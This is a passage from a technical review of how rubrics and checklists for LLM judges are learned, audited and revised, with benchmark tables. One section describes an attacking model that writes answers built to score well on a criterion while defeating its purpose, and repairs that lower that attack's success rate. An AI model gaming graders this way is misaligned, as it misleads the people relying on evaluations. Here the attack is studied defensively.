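2. A judge compares the two answers using those criteria. If it picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times.
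3. After every ten pairs, a program adds the new criteria to a pool and selects a varied subset.
4. When new pairs stop adding variety, the program stops, and the method organizes the remaining criteria under five headings.

The check in step 2 is easy to pass because the model knows which answer people preferred when it writes the criteria. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the model's first criteria picked the preferred answer for 86.1% of pairs, and revision raised this to 95.8%. Criteria that pass can justify the choice people made for one pair, but people may have made it for other reasons.

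For step 3, an embedding model gives criteria with similar meanings similar vectors, or lists of numbers. The program then maximizes the coding rate, which measures how varied a set of vectors is:

C = ½ ln det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

Here E is a matrix with one column for each criterion, n is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. The entries of EᵀE measure how similar each pair of criteria is. The determinant, det, is larger when the columns of E point in different directions, much as two sticks of fixed length span the largest area at right angles.

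If every vector has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of ½ ln 5, or 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises the rate to ½ ln 9, or 1.10, while adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. Adding a copy to a set of two unrelated criteria lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07, because the number of criteria, n, grows but the copy adds nothing new. The program repeatedly adds the criterion that raises the rate most, and stops when the gain becomes negligible.

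The coding rate favors variety, regardless of whether a criterion predicts preferences. An odd criterion from a single pair can therefore be kept because no other criterion resembles it. The selection still seems to help. Qwen3-32B scored 82.3% on RewardBench 2 when judging with the selected criteria, compared with 79.1% with a random selection from the same pool.

On HelpSteer3, the process stopped after 70 pairs and left about 60 criteria. Xie and colleagues compared this rubric with two hand-written prompts, from the Arena-Hard and MT-Bench benchmarks. They also learned a second rubric from UltraFeedback, where the labels came from GPT-4 instead of people. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks that they didn't use for learning.

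| Judge | No rubric | Arena-Hard prompt | MT-Bench prompt | Learned from people | Learned from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 82.3% | 82.0% | 84.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5% | 82.9% | 80.6% | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 77.9% | 71.3% | 79.3% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 88.9% | 88.0% |

Across all six judges, the rubric learned from human labels beat the better hand-written prompt by 0.8 to 3.3 points. Qwen3-32B wrote the criteria, so the gains carry over to judges other than the model that wrote them. The gains also depend little on which pairs are used. In five runs with different pairs, the standard deviation on each benchmark was below 0.4 points.

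Xie and colleagues emphasize that Qwen3-8B with this rubric outperforms a reward model (a model trained to score answers) that learned from 26 million pairs. But Qwen3-8B had most of its ability before it received anything from the 70 pairs, since it averages 81.8% without a rubric, against 82.0% for the reward model.

The rubric learned from GPT-4's labels did nearly as well as the one learned from human labels, so the human labels probably contributed little that was specific to those raters. The criteria are general, such as verifying names and numbers, following the requested format exactly and leaving out filler. A model might have written much the same list from a description of the task alone, but the study didn't include a rubric generated that way for comparison.

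### Auditing and repairing learned criteria

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) include that comparison in *PReMISE*, though they have no hand-written rubric. They took 1,000 pairs from each of four preference collections and had a model list 5 to 15 differences between the two answers in every pair. They then merged similar criteria in several rounds and selected about 20 for each collection, favoring those that came up often.

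Some of the selected criteria are strange. One from UltraFeedback requires exactly three bullet points under every category. In the rubric from HH-RLHF, a collection about helpfulness and harmlessness, one criterion rewards asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous, but another rewards answering without "requesting further input". Both may describe real preferences for different requests, but the rubric doesn't specify when each applies.

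Choosing criteria by how often they come up also ignores which answer they favor. For example, the answers in many pairs may differ in length, while the longer one wins only half the time. Roy and colleagues therefore added a repair step. A judge scores both answers in the original pairs on each criterion, and the criterion stays only if the preferred answer scores higher often enough.

They tested the rubrics on 3,000 other pairs from each collection. The table shows the average share of pairs in which the judge picked the answer people preferred. AgentEval is a generated rubric with criteria such as helpfulness and accuracy.

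| Rubric | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.3% | 66.4% |
| AgentEval (generated) | 67.1% | 70.2% | 66.1% |
| PReMISE before repair (learned) | 65.2% | 67.9% | 63.6% |
| PReMISE after repair (learned) | 68.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
| Auto-Rubric (learned) | 68.1% | 70.3% | 66.4% |

Roy and colleagues highlight the improvement from repair, which averages 3.6 points across all their tests. Most of that gain only undoes the harm from the unrepaired criteria. With the repaired rubric, all three judges score within a point of their results with no rubric. A second prompt, which had the judge score each criterion before choosing, gave no better result. Under that prompt, Kimi K2.5 scored 70.5% with or without the repaired rubric, and Qwen3-32B fell from 68.7% to 67.0%.

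Auto-Rubric also gained almost nothing here, unlike in Xie and colleagues' tests. One reason may be that its rubric in Roy and colleagues' run on UltraFeedback consisted of 20 narrow criteria, of which only 3% on average applied to a given request. Most requests therefore had no relevant criterion, which left the judge with practically no rubric. The benchmarks also differ. Xie and colleagues' include JudgeBench, where one answer is correct, while Roy and colleagues tried to predict ordinary preferences, on which people often disagree.

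Roy and colleagues' other repair makes criteria harder to exploit. An attacking model writes answers meant to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. An attack succeeds if the judge gives the answer at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model confirms that it is an exploit. A repair model then edits the criterion, for instance by adding to "Response is well-structured and organized" an instruction not to reward headings without content. The edits reduced the attack success rate from 46.4% to 36.0% and hardly changed accuracy on the preference pairs, which went from 65.0% to 64.9%. In a check of 42 answers, the confirming model flagged 22 as exploits, but a majority of three people agreed on only 16 of them.

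### The standard, the raters or the judge

The studies differ in how well they can separate a clearer standard from the habits of the raters or the faults of a judge.

| Method | Human labels used for learning | Tested on new items | Tested with a different judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect-and-Revise | 200 essays per dataset | Yes, from the same datasets | No |
| TRUE | Number not reported | Not reported | Yes, two Llama models |
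| ExecJudges-L | Up to 16 passages per topic in the main test | Yes, for the same topics | Not applicable, since programs do the grading |
| Auto-Rubric | 70 pairs | Yes, from other benchmarks | Yes |
| PReMISE | 1,000 pairs per collection | Yes, from the same collections | Yes, three judges |

The rubrics in Reflect-and-Revise are the most likely to be fitted to a judge's faults. Each model refined its own rubric to correct its own errors, and Harada and colleagues tested the rubric only with that model. They already have the rubrics and the test essays, so they could easily try GPT-4.1's refined rubric with Gemini. If it also brought Gemini's scores closer to human scores, the rules would have to contain something about the essays or the raters. If it made Gemini too generous, the rules would mostly be a correction for GPT-4.1.

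Testing a second judge can't show whether a rule reflects the intended standard or the raters' habits, because a rule that describes a habit will help any judge that follows it agree with those raters. In ExecJudges, one query is about what a family advocate does, and a passage describes the duties of a *child* advocate. The programs written without labels gave the passage 0. The labeled examples for this topic included passages on victim advocates and nurse advocates that the assessor had graded 2, so the programs written with labels accepted other kinds of advocate and gave this passage 2, as the assessor had. Accepting them may be what NIST meant by "some answer", or the assessor may have been generous. New labels from a different assessor could help settle this, but none of the five studies collected any.

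Labels can also reflect accidents, such as which of several possible fixes a developer chose in the code-retrieval data. A model that has to explain every label will also generate reasons for the accidental ones.

None of these studies gave people the same labels and asked them to improve the hand-written rubric. Someone who read only the essays that the judge scored least accurately might well notice that it was too strict and add a sentence to the official guide. A later experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels, because it uses the same judge to compare checklists that were written by hand, generated, or learned from labels.

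## Hand-written, generated and label-taught checklists under one judge

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, using reports on computer security. They invented 12 cloud systems, or environments, and wrote an inventory of the settings in each. A report has to list the security weaknesses in an inventory. The judge receives the inventory, one report and a checklist, and answers yes or no to each criterion, or check. A report passes only if every answer is yes.

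In one environment, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and logging is off for the account that holds them, so nobody can tell who has read them. A correct report must contain both findings. It may leave out the minor matters that the inventory also lists, such as missing locks on the storage accounts.

Each environment comes with two correct reports and four that have one flaw each: a missed finding, an invented finding, a finding about the wrong account, or an exaggerated danger. That makes 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones. The three kinds of checklist are:

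- Hand-written: six checks per environment, which the researchers wrote to fit the planted findings.
- Generated: checks that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from the inventories alone. One version has exactly 12 per environment, and a separate draft has 4 to 10.
- Label-taught: a learned rubric. Opus revised the generated draft once, after seeing 36 reports from four environments with a pass or fail label, the judge's verdict and its answer to each check.

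The labels for the security reports are based on which reports the researchers had made flawed, so they aren't human labels. The prompt, however, told Opus that security analysts had supplied the labels.

### What the checks require

The table shows the share of correct reports that passed, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. Both checklists caught every flawed report in all three layouts.

| Layout | Hand-written, 6 checks | Generated, 12 checks |
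|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for each check | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| All checks in one paragraph, one verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each check scored 1 to 5, at least 4 needed | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Changing the judge made as little difference as changing the layout. Sonnet, Opus and the smaller Haiku 5.5 passed 95.8 to 100% of correct reports with the hand-written checklist and 0 to 4.2% with the generated one.

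The generated checks failed correct reports because they required content that the task didn't. In the payroll environment, a report had to recommend closing public access to the folder, mention the missing locks or a similar minor gap, and give a remedy for every finding. The correct reports did none of this. Even the four checks that Opus ranked most important passed only 20.8% of correct reports, so the length of the list wasn't the main problem. Zhang and colleagues also found that generated criteria in RubricBench were often strict without being necessary.

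The 92-point gap doesn't show that people write checks that much better than models do, because the researchers had information that Opus lacked. They knew which two findings they had planted and which other items were optional. Opus had to write exactly 12 checks for each environment from only the inventories and a short description of the task, so it had to guess what a correct report must contain. A security expert in the same position might also have required a recommended fix. A fairer test would give Opus the requirements for a correct report, or give outside experts only the inventories.

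The judge mattered much more when the instructions were vague. Asgari and colleagues also had judges rate reports from 1 to 5 on three general qualities, such as completeness, and passed only those with top marks. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. Without any rubric, all three passed every correct report but also passed 75 to 100% of the reports that missed a finding.

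All three judges are Claude models, so other judges might differ more. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) used judges from three companies to grade conversations for deception. A conversation passed only if it met every applicable criterion in a rubric of ten. On the same 120 conversations with GPT-5.5, the pass rate was 80% with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, 82% with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Grok 4.3. On conversations with Grok 4.3, the judges' pass rates were 67%, 50% and 97%, in the same order. The gaps may be this large partly because deciding whether a statement is misleading takes more judgment than deciding whether a report mentions a folder.

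### When one failed check fails the output

As the first section showed, if an output must pass ten checks and each check wrongly fails 5% of good outputs, only about 60% of good outputs pass all ten, assuming the errors are independent. Someone who reviewed the checks one by one might not notice the problem, because each check looks reliable on its own.

Errors are often correlated, which reduces the effect. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, considers 20 tests that each wrongly fail 5% of good candidates. The share of good candidates that pass every test is 36% if the errors are independent but 56% if they are moderately correlated, because the failures are then concentrated on fewer candidates. Correlation also helps bad candidates. If each test wrongly passes 30% of them, the share that pass all 20 rises from practically zero to about one in a thousand.

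Allowing one failed check is another way to avoid rejecting good outputs. With ten independent checks and the same 5% error rate, it raises the share of good outputs that pass from 60% to 91%. On Asgari and colleagues' generated draft, it raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. But a flawed output then passes if only one check catches it.

However, small errors don't explain why the generated checklists did so badly. A single check that requires unnecessary content can make a checklist reject nearly every correct report. Asgari and colleagues found that multiplying the checks' pass rates within each environment predicted the overall pass rate to within two points. This is weak evidence that errors are independent, because the product always equals the overall pass rate when each check passes either all or none of the correct reports.

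Judges seem to rarely reject points that are present when the checks are clear. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 short science answers and lists of ten points to look for. The model wrongly rejected only 0.1% of the points that were present, so about 99% of complete answers would pass all ten checks. It was much more likely to be too lenient, accepting 10.4% of the points that were absent.

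Some evaluators apply the all-must-pass rule only to the most important criteria. Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, wrote 1,287 criteria for 60 programming tasks but required only 374 of them, about six per task, for a pass. Two engineers agreed on 85% of verdicts on single criteria, about as often as model graders agreed with an engineer. If the engineers' disagreements were independent, they would give the same verdicts on all six criteria only 38% of the time.

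### Sharing the credit among checks

Improving a checklist requires knowing which checks catch flaws and which fail good outputs. Several checks may fail the same output, so counting failures isn't enough. Asgari and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide responsibility for a failed output among the checks. The method adds the checks one at a time, records how much each changes the result, and averages these changes over every possible order.

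Let F be the set of checks to which the judge answered no, and |F| their number. If the checks join the list in random order, the output fails as soon as the first member of F joins, and later checks change nothing. A check outside F never changes the verdict, so its share is 0. Each check in F is equally likely to come first among them, so the share of check j is:

φⱼ = 1/|F| if j is in F, and 0 otherwise

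The shares for each failed output add up to 1. A check's share counts as credit if the output is flawed and as blame if it is correct. The formula uses only the answers the judge has already given.

Suppose a checklist for the payroll environment has three checks. Check A requires the report to name the public folder, B to mention the missing logs, and C to recommend a fix. Report 1 only names the folder, so it is flawed and fails B and C. B comes before C in three of the six possible orders of the checks, and after it in the other three, so each gets half the credit for failing the report. Report 2 contains both findings but no recommendation. It is correct and fails only C, so C gets all the blame for failing it.

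| Check | Report 1 (flawed) | Report 2 (correct) | Total credit | Total blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: names the folder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: mentions the missing logs | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C: recommends a fix | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Removing C lets the correct report pass, and B still catches the flawed one. B then has a "unique catch", a flawed output that no other check catches, so removing B too would let the flawed report through. The shares need recalculating after every change. Check A has no credit only because neither report omits the folder, so a low score can also mean that the labeled examples don't include the flaw that the check looks for.

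### Flaws the authors did not foresee

A larger test set adds three reports per environment, which the judge grades against an inventory with one extra weakness. One report is correct and mentions the extra weakness, and another contains an invented finding. The third is one of the original correct reports, which is now incomplete because it omits the extra weakness. The researchers call this an unplanned miss. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

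| Checklist | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught | Unplanned misses caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 35 of 36 | 60 of 72 | 0 of 12 | 90.3% |
| Generated draft | 2 of 36 | 71 of 72 | 11 or 12 of 12 | 52.1% |
| Label-taught | 30 of 36 | 72 of 72 | 12 of 12 | 91.7% |

The hand-written and label-taught checklists are about equally good overall but make opposite errors. The hand-written checks cover only the planted scenario, so they miss any other omission. Opus revised the generated draft by making recommendations optional and adding an open check on whether the report mentions every other real weakness in the inventory.

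The unplanned misses weren't entirely new to Opus, though. According to the paper, nobody who wrote or revised a rubric saw the extended inventories, but the prompt it reproduces quotes the extra weakness beside some of the labeled reports. In the four environments with labels, Opus could therefore see that a report failed for omitting it. Opus still had to apply this to the other eight environments, where the checklist caught all eight unplanned misses. The people who wrote the checks by hand could have added the same open check if they had thought of it.

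The label-taught checklist also did worse on correct reports from environments without labels. It passed all 12 in the four labeled environments and 18 of 24 in the others, where the hand-written checklist passed 23. Checks left over from the generated draft caused all six of its failures.

Plain accuracy can hide how bad the generated draft is. If a share f of the reports is flawed, and a checklist passes a share c of correct reports and catches a share d of flawed ones, its accuracy is (1 − f)c + fd. On a set that is 90% flawed, the generated draft scores 89% and the hand-written checklist 85%, although the draft rejects almost every correct report. With each checklist's c and d held fixed, the draft scores higher once more than about 86% of reports are flawed (Asgari and colleagues put this threshold at 80%). Researchers often build test sets by planting defects, so such proportions aren't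 unusual. Balanced accuracy, which Collot and colleagues recommend, doesn't depend on f.

### Review by a model without labels

Asgari and colleagues then had models review the hand-written and label-taught checklists for ambiguity and gaps, without any labels. After four rounds, Sonnet judged the reports again.

| Reviewer | Hand-written: correct passed | Hand-written: unplanned misses caught | Label-taught: correct passed | Label-taught: unplanned misses caught |
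|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Opus, first run | 6% | 92% | 78% | 25% |
| Opus, second run | 11% | 92% | 81% | 8% |
| Sonnet | 64% | 33% | 67% | 25% |
| Haiku | 6% | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| Opus, same number of checks | 72% | 25% | 81% | 17% |
| Opus, deleting or merging only | 100% | 0% | 83% | 100% |

With the hand-written checklist, the reviewers mainly added requirements for recommended fixes. The revised versions caught more unplanned misses, but mostly because they failed nearly everything. With the label-taught checklist, the reviewers' edits did the most damage to the open check. Opus deleted it as "vague", Sonnet turned it into a fixed list of items, and Haiku sometimes added a note that the inventory contained no further weaknesses.

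Opus had some reason to delete the check. In the payroll environment, the check gave weak key management as an example, but the inventory Opus was reviewing had no such weakness. Opus also couldn't tell from the prompt that the check came from labels. The prompt asked reviewers to look for gaps, which encouraged them to add requirements. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can't recover an unstated standard by rereading a checklist. It is weaker evidence about a reviewer with a full description of what a report must contain. The reviewers were also all Claude models, and other models might add different requirements.

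Having Opus write its own test cases didn't help either. It wrote reports meant to pass or fail, and the judge's verdicts matched the intended results on 71 or 72 of 72 in every round. But with the generated draft, the judge still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports, because Opus had included recommendations in the reports meant to pass.

Asgari and colleagues report that reviewers deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had caught something no other check caught and only 2 carried any blame. These figures probably overstate the loss, because a program counted a check as deleted if no new check had similar wording. After Opus reviewed the checks in the payroll environment, the program found no match for five of the six hand-written ones, although the new checks covered the same subjects.

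The researchers propose a gate that accepts or rejects each change separately. It has four main rules:

- Keep any check that has a unique catch on a labeled output.
- Reject a new check that fails any correct output.
- Reject a rewrite that fails another correct output or loses a unique catch.
- Don't change or remove checks that came from people or labels.

They tested the gate on the eight environments outside the labeled examples, hiding each report's label while scoring it. In nine of ten series of revisions, quality stayed within five points of the starting level. The last rule was essential for unplanned misses because each environment had only one, so hiding its label also hid the evidence that the open check was useful. In the tenth series, the gate accepted Sonnet's rewrite of the open check as a new check, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%.

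Leaving the checklist unrevised would also have kept it at its starting level. A gate is more useful than a ban on revisions only if it lets improvements through, and there is little sign of that here. Only one gated series that started from the hand-written checklist has full results, and in that series the checklist still caught no unplanned misses.

### Results on human labels

Two further tests used human labels. The first used 146 conversation summaries from SummEdits, which people had marked as consistent or inconsistent with the source. The second used 160 answers and news summaries from *RAGTruth* (2024), in which two annotators checked every response for unsupported statements and agreed on 91.8% of them. Half of each sample had no errors. Opus wrote ten general checks for each dataset, in order of importance. Nobody wrote a checklist by hand for either dataset, so all three kinds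 can be compared only on the security reports.

| Checks | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: flawed caught | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: flawed caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| First 3 | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| First 6 | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| All 10 | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On RAGTruth, balanced accuracy was about the same with three checks (85.0%) as with none (84.4%), but it fell to 68.1% with all ten. One question was why Oracle had two chief executives, and an answer explained that the founder had stepped down and two people had replaced him. The annotators accepted this answer, but it failed a check against inferences that go beyond the source.

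The layout also mattered on RAGTruth, though not on the security reports. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, 75.0% of good responses passed. An overall verdict probably lets the judge pass a good answer despite one doubtful inference.

Opus then revised the ten checks using 46 labeled summaries from SummEdits and 48 labeled responses from RAGTruth. On the remaining items, the share of good outputs that passed rose from 72.5% to 78.4% on SummEdits and from 42.9% to 71.4% on RAGTruth, while the share of flawed outputs caught changed little. This brought balanced accuracy to 80.0% on SummEdits and 80.4% on RAGTruth. Without any checklist, the judge had scored 83.6% and 84.4% on the full samples. The two sets of items differ slightly, but there is no sign that the judge agreed with people more when it used the label-taught checklists than when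 it had no rubric.

Two rounds of review without labels undid much of the improvement. The share of good outputs that passed fell to 58.8% on SummEdits and 48.2% on RAGTruth. The gate raised this share back to 71.4% on RAGTruth but only to 68.6% on SummEdits, partly because what Opus had learned from SummEdits was often a clause within a check, which the gate protected less well.

On RAGTruth, Opus restored a strict check on copied details, on the ground that a wrong number is unfaithful even in a minor detail. This reading of "faithful" is sensible but conflicts with the labels. The annotators may have considered such errors too small to matter, or may have missed them. If they missed them, the stricter check was more accurate even though it agreed less with the labels. Asking new annotators specifically about minor details would help settle this.

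## Rewriting the clauses on which judges disagree

The models that revised Asgari and colleagues' checklists without labels had little to go on except the wording. If several judges reach different verdicts when they apply the same clause to the same output, that is a further clue that the clause may be unclear, and a model could use it to rewrite the clause without human labels. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether such rewriting makes judges agree more with one another, and whether it also makes them agree more with people.

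### Finding and editing contested clauses

Their procedure has five steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric for each quality into separate clauses.
2. Five judges give a verdict on every clause, with a short explanation, for a fifth of the data.
3. A program calculates how often two judges gave different verdicts on each clause. If three judges pass an output and two fail it, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of judges disagree.
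4. The program selects the clauses with the most disagreement, up to five per quality and never more than half of them.
5. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, using the outputs that divided the judges and the judges' explanations. If there are outputs that all five judges passed and others that all five failed, it attaches one or two of each as examples.

As a control, the editor did the same to an equal number of clauses drawn at random from those the program hadn't selected. It rewrote 23 clauses in each version. A planned step would have assigned some clauses to simple programs, but the editor found none of the 75 clauses suitable.

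The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They graded three sets of outputs that people had already labeled:

- SummEval: 400 news summaries, which three experts had rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.
- HealthBench: 1,000 medical answers, each with physicians' yes-or-no verdicts on one criterion.
- USR Topical-Chat: 360 chat replies, which three people had rated on six qualities, such as whether the reply is engaging.

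Han and Kim sent 129,770 requests to the judges. Before the evaluation, they recorded their hypotheses, measures and tests in a version-controlled file, though not in an outside registry. They counted a change in agreement between the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. They also adjusted the significance tests for the nine main comparisons.

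### More consensus on one dataset

The table shows alpha, which measures agreement between the judges, and how well their combined verdict agrees with people. The measure of agreement with people is Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's correlation for USR.

| Rubric | SummEval, judges | SummEval, people | HealthBench, judges | HealthBench, people | USR, judges | USR, people |
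|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.375 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| Split into clauses only | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.358 | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| Contested clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 | 0.362 | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.359 | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.748 |
| Whole rubric rewritten once | 0.570 | 0.501 | 0.389 | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.732 |

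On SummEval, rewriting the contested clauses raised alpha by 0.069 over the original rubric (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092) and by 0.074 over the control. Agreement with the experts did not detectably change (tau differed by −0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021).

Neither measure met the criterion for an effect on the other two datasets. On USR, alpha rose by 0.027, which is below the threshold. On HealthBench, macro F1 fell by 0.023, but this wasn't significant after the adjustment for nine tests. The HealthBench test was weak because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items. Alpha on those items would have had to rise by roughly 0.33 to raise the overall alpha by 0.05.

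On SummEval, editing the control clauses didn't make judges agree more. Alpha stayed at 0.572, even though the editor and the rule for adding examples were the same. In Huynh and colleagues' tests, by contrast, examples and background improved GPT-4o's grading without any search for contested clauses. Rewording alone doesn't explain the gain either, since the single rewrite of the whole rubric also covered the contested clauses and left alpha at 0.570. The editor probably needed to see which outputs divided the judges, or the judges needed the examples.

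The rise in agreement doesn't seem to be explained by the editor and three of the judges all being Claude models. On SummEval, average weighted kappa rose from 0.707 to 0.757 among the three Claude judges, and from 0.578 to 0.654 among the three small judges from different companies.

The interval for human agreement includes both an increase of 0.021 in tau and a fall of 0.037, so the result does not rule out an effect in either direction. If there are no ties, the increase would mean that about one more pair of summaries in a hundred is in the experts' order, and the fall would mean about two fewer.

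When five judges' scores are averaged, higher agreement between the judges should also produce only a small gain. Suppose each judge's score is a shared assessment plus independent random error, and any two judges' scores have a correlation of r. The average of five judges then correlates with the shared assessment at √(5r / (1 + 4r)). With alpha as a rough stand-in for r, the rise from 0.577 to 0.646 increases this correlation by under 2%, compared with almost 6% for a single judge. The five-judge increase would take tau from 0.501 to about 0.509, so even if the new wording had done nothing but remove random error, this test would probably not have detected the benefit.

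Some evidence suggests that the rewriting did more than remove random error. After it, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were slightly less consistent when they graded the same summaries repeatedly. Judges' agreement with people was also lower after rewriting the contested clauses than after rewriting the control clauses, by 0.022 on SummEval, 0.007 on HealthBench and 0.012 on USR. All three intervals include zero, and all three differences would favor the control by chance one time in eight, so they are only weak evidence that the rewriting moved judges away from people.

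### How a clearer clause can go wrong

Suppose a rubric for news summaries contains the clause "The summary leaves out unimportant details." An article reports that a city will close a bridge for repairs, and one summary includes the cost. Two judges consider the cost important and pass the summary, while three fail it. The editor sees the split and changes the clause to "Fail the summary if it includes figures that aren't needed to understand what happened, such as costs," and all five judges then fail the summary.

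| | Judges who pass the summary | Pairs of judges that agree | Judges who match people, if people wanted the cost | Judges who match people, if they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 of 5 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| After | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The judges agree completely after the edit, whichever reading the human raters had in mind, and the editor cannot find out which one that was. Even if the editor guessed correctly, the panel's combined verdict is no closer to the raters', because the majority verdict is "fail" both before and after the edit.

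Some contested clauses have only one sensible reading, and those are safer to rewrite. A response meets one HealthBench criterion only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response asked follow-up questions and should fail, then returned "true" for "criteria met". GPT-6 Luna also passed the response. Han and Kim present this as the kind of problem their procedure is meant to find, but the criterion wasn't among the five it selected. Before the selection, they had changed the output instructions and raised Luna's reasoning setting, and these changes may have fixed the error.

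They advise using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what each clause should mean. That seems right, since in the bridge example a single label from someone who knew the raters' standard would have settled what the clause should mean.

### Dropping contested criteria instead

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use the same signal to discard criteria. For each criterion, they count the outputs on which all the judges agree, a, and the outputs graded, t, and calculate

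q = (1 + a) / (2 + t)

The strictest version keeps a criterion only if q is at least 0.80. With 10 outputs, a criterion stays if the judges are unanimous on 9 of them (q = 0.83) but not if they are unanimous on only 8 (q = 0.75).

This is a softer form of a rule that Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) used in *FinResearchBench II*. They had models write 14,450 criteria for financial reports and kept a criterion only if three judges agreed on all ten reports it applied to, which left 25.5% of the criteria. Chen and colleagues point out that a rule this strict discards many good criteria by chance. If each judge is wrong on 4.5% of verdicts, independently of the others, all three agree on a given report 87% of the time, but on all ten reports only 25% of the time.

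Chen and colleagues tested their filter on data from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 lawyers graded answers to 30 legal tasks. The judges' majority verdict agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.604 on all the criteria and 0.743 on those the filter kept.

The second figure, however, is higher because it leaves out the criteria on which the judges disagreed, not because any verdicts changed. Suppose judges match people on 95% of verdicts for half of the criteria and on 65% for the other half. Their overall agreement with people is 80%, and dropping the harder half raises it to 95%.

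The increase still shows that disagreement among judges helps predict their disagreement with people, because the filter used no human labels. The link is weak on JudgmentBench, where the correlation between q and agreement with the human labels was only 0.127. Chen and colleagues don't report how many criteria the filter kept on JudgmentBench, but it kept 286 of 624 on one group of financial tasks and 81 of 195 on another, so it dropped more than half in each.

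Whether it was right to drop those criteria depends on why the judges disagreed. Luan and colleagues had three financial analysts and three judges grade the same 4,052 items. The analysts were split on 17% of the items where the judges were unanimous and on 60% of the items where the judges were split. Disagreement among judges is therefore a good warning that a criterion is unclear to people as well. But the analysts all agreed on the other 40% of the items that split the judges, so dropping a criterion because judges disagree on it can remove something people could have graded.

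Such a filter probably also narrows the rubric, by removing more criteria about insight than about following instructions. When Luan and colleagues ran a judge three times, its verdicts changed on 10.0% of items about insight and 6.9% of items about following instructions. Requiring stable verdicts on all ten reports would widen this gap. If changes were independent, the filter would keep about 49% of the criteria on instructions and 35% of those on insight.

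Easy criteria, by contrast, pass the agreement filter because judges agree on them. Of the 1,087 criteria that survived Luan and colleagues' first rule but gave every report the same majority verdict, 1,056 were always met. Luan and colleagues removed these in a second step. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) used a filter aimed mainly at criteria that don't help to compare models. It lowered the share of unanimous verdicts from 87.6% to 83.8% but widened the average gap between neighboring models by 47%.

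The filter also can't remove errors that all the judges share. If every judge is too lenient on a criterion, they agree, so the filter keeps the criterion. On JudgmentBench, the judges answered yes 55.6 to 62.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for people.

Even a judge that agreed perfectly with the lawyers' verdicts might measure quality poorly. Yang and colleagues prompted a model to write answers at three levels of quality. Rankings based on the lawyers' rubric scores had an average correlation of 0.150 with the intended order, compared with 0.908 for rankings based on their choices between two answers. The gap was smaller for single judgments, where the better answer won 54% of the time by rubric score and 67% by direct choice. The better answers were also longer, and under one assumption about length, that difference accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for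 them.

A fairer test of the filter would use the full rubric and the reduced one to predict these 1,530 direct choices by lawyers. If the reduced rubric predicted them at least as well, dropping the criteria would have done little harm.

### Conventions that aren't in the rubric

Rewriting or dropping contested clauses does not change the clauses on which judges agree, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives reasons to worry about those too. A decision model is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The table gives average quadratic weighted kappas for one such model, Jev, and three language models on the seven sets of human scale ratings. The last column compares each rater with the others.

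| Material | Between judges | Judges and labels | Between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | Not available |
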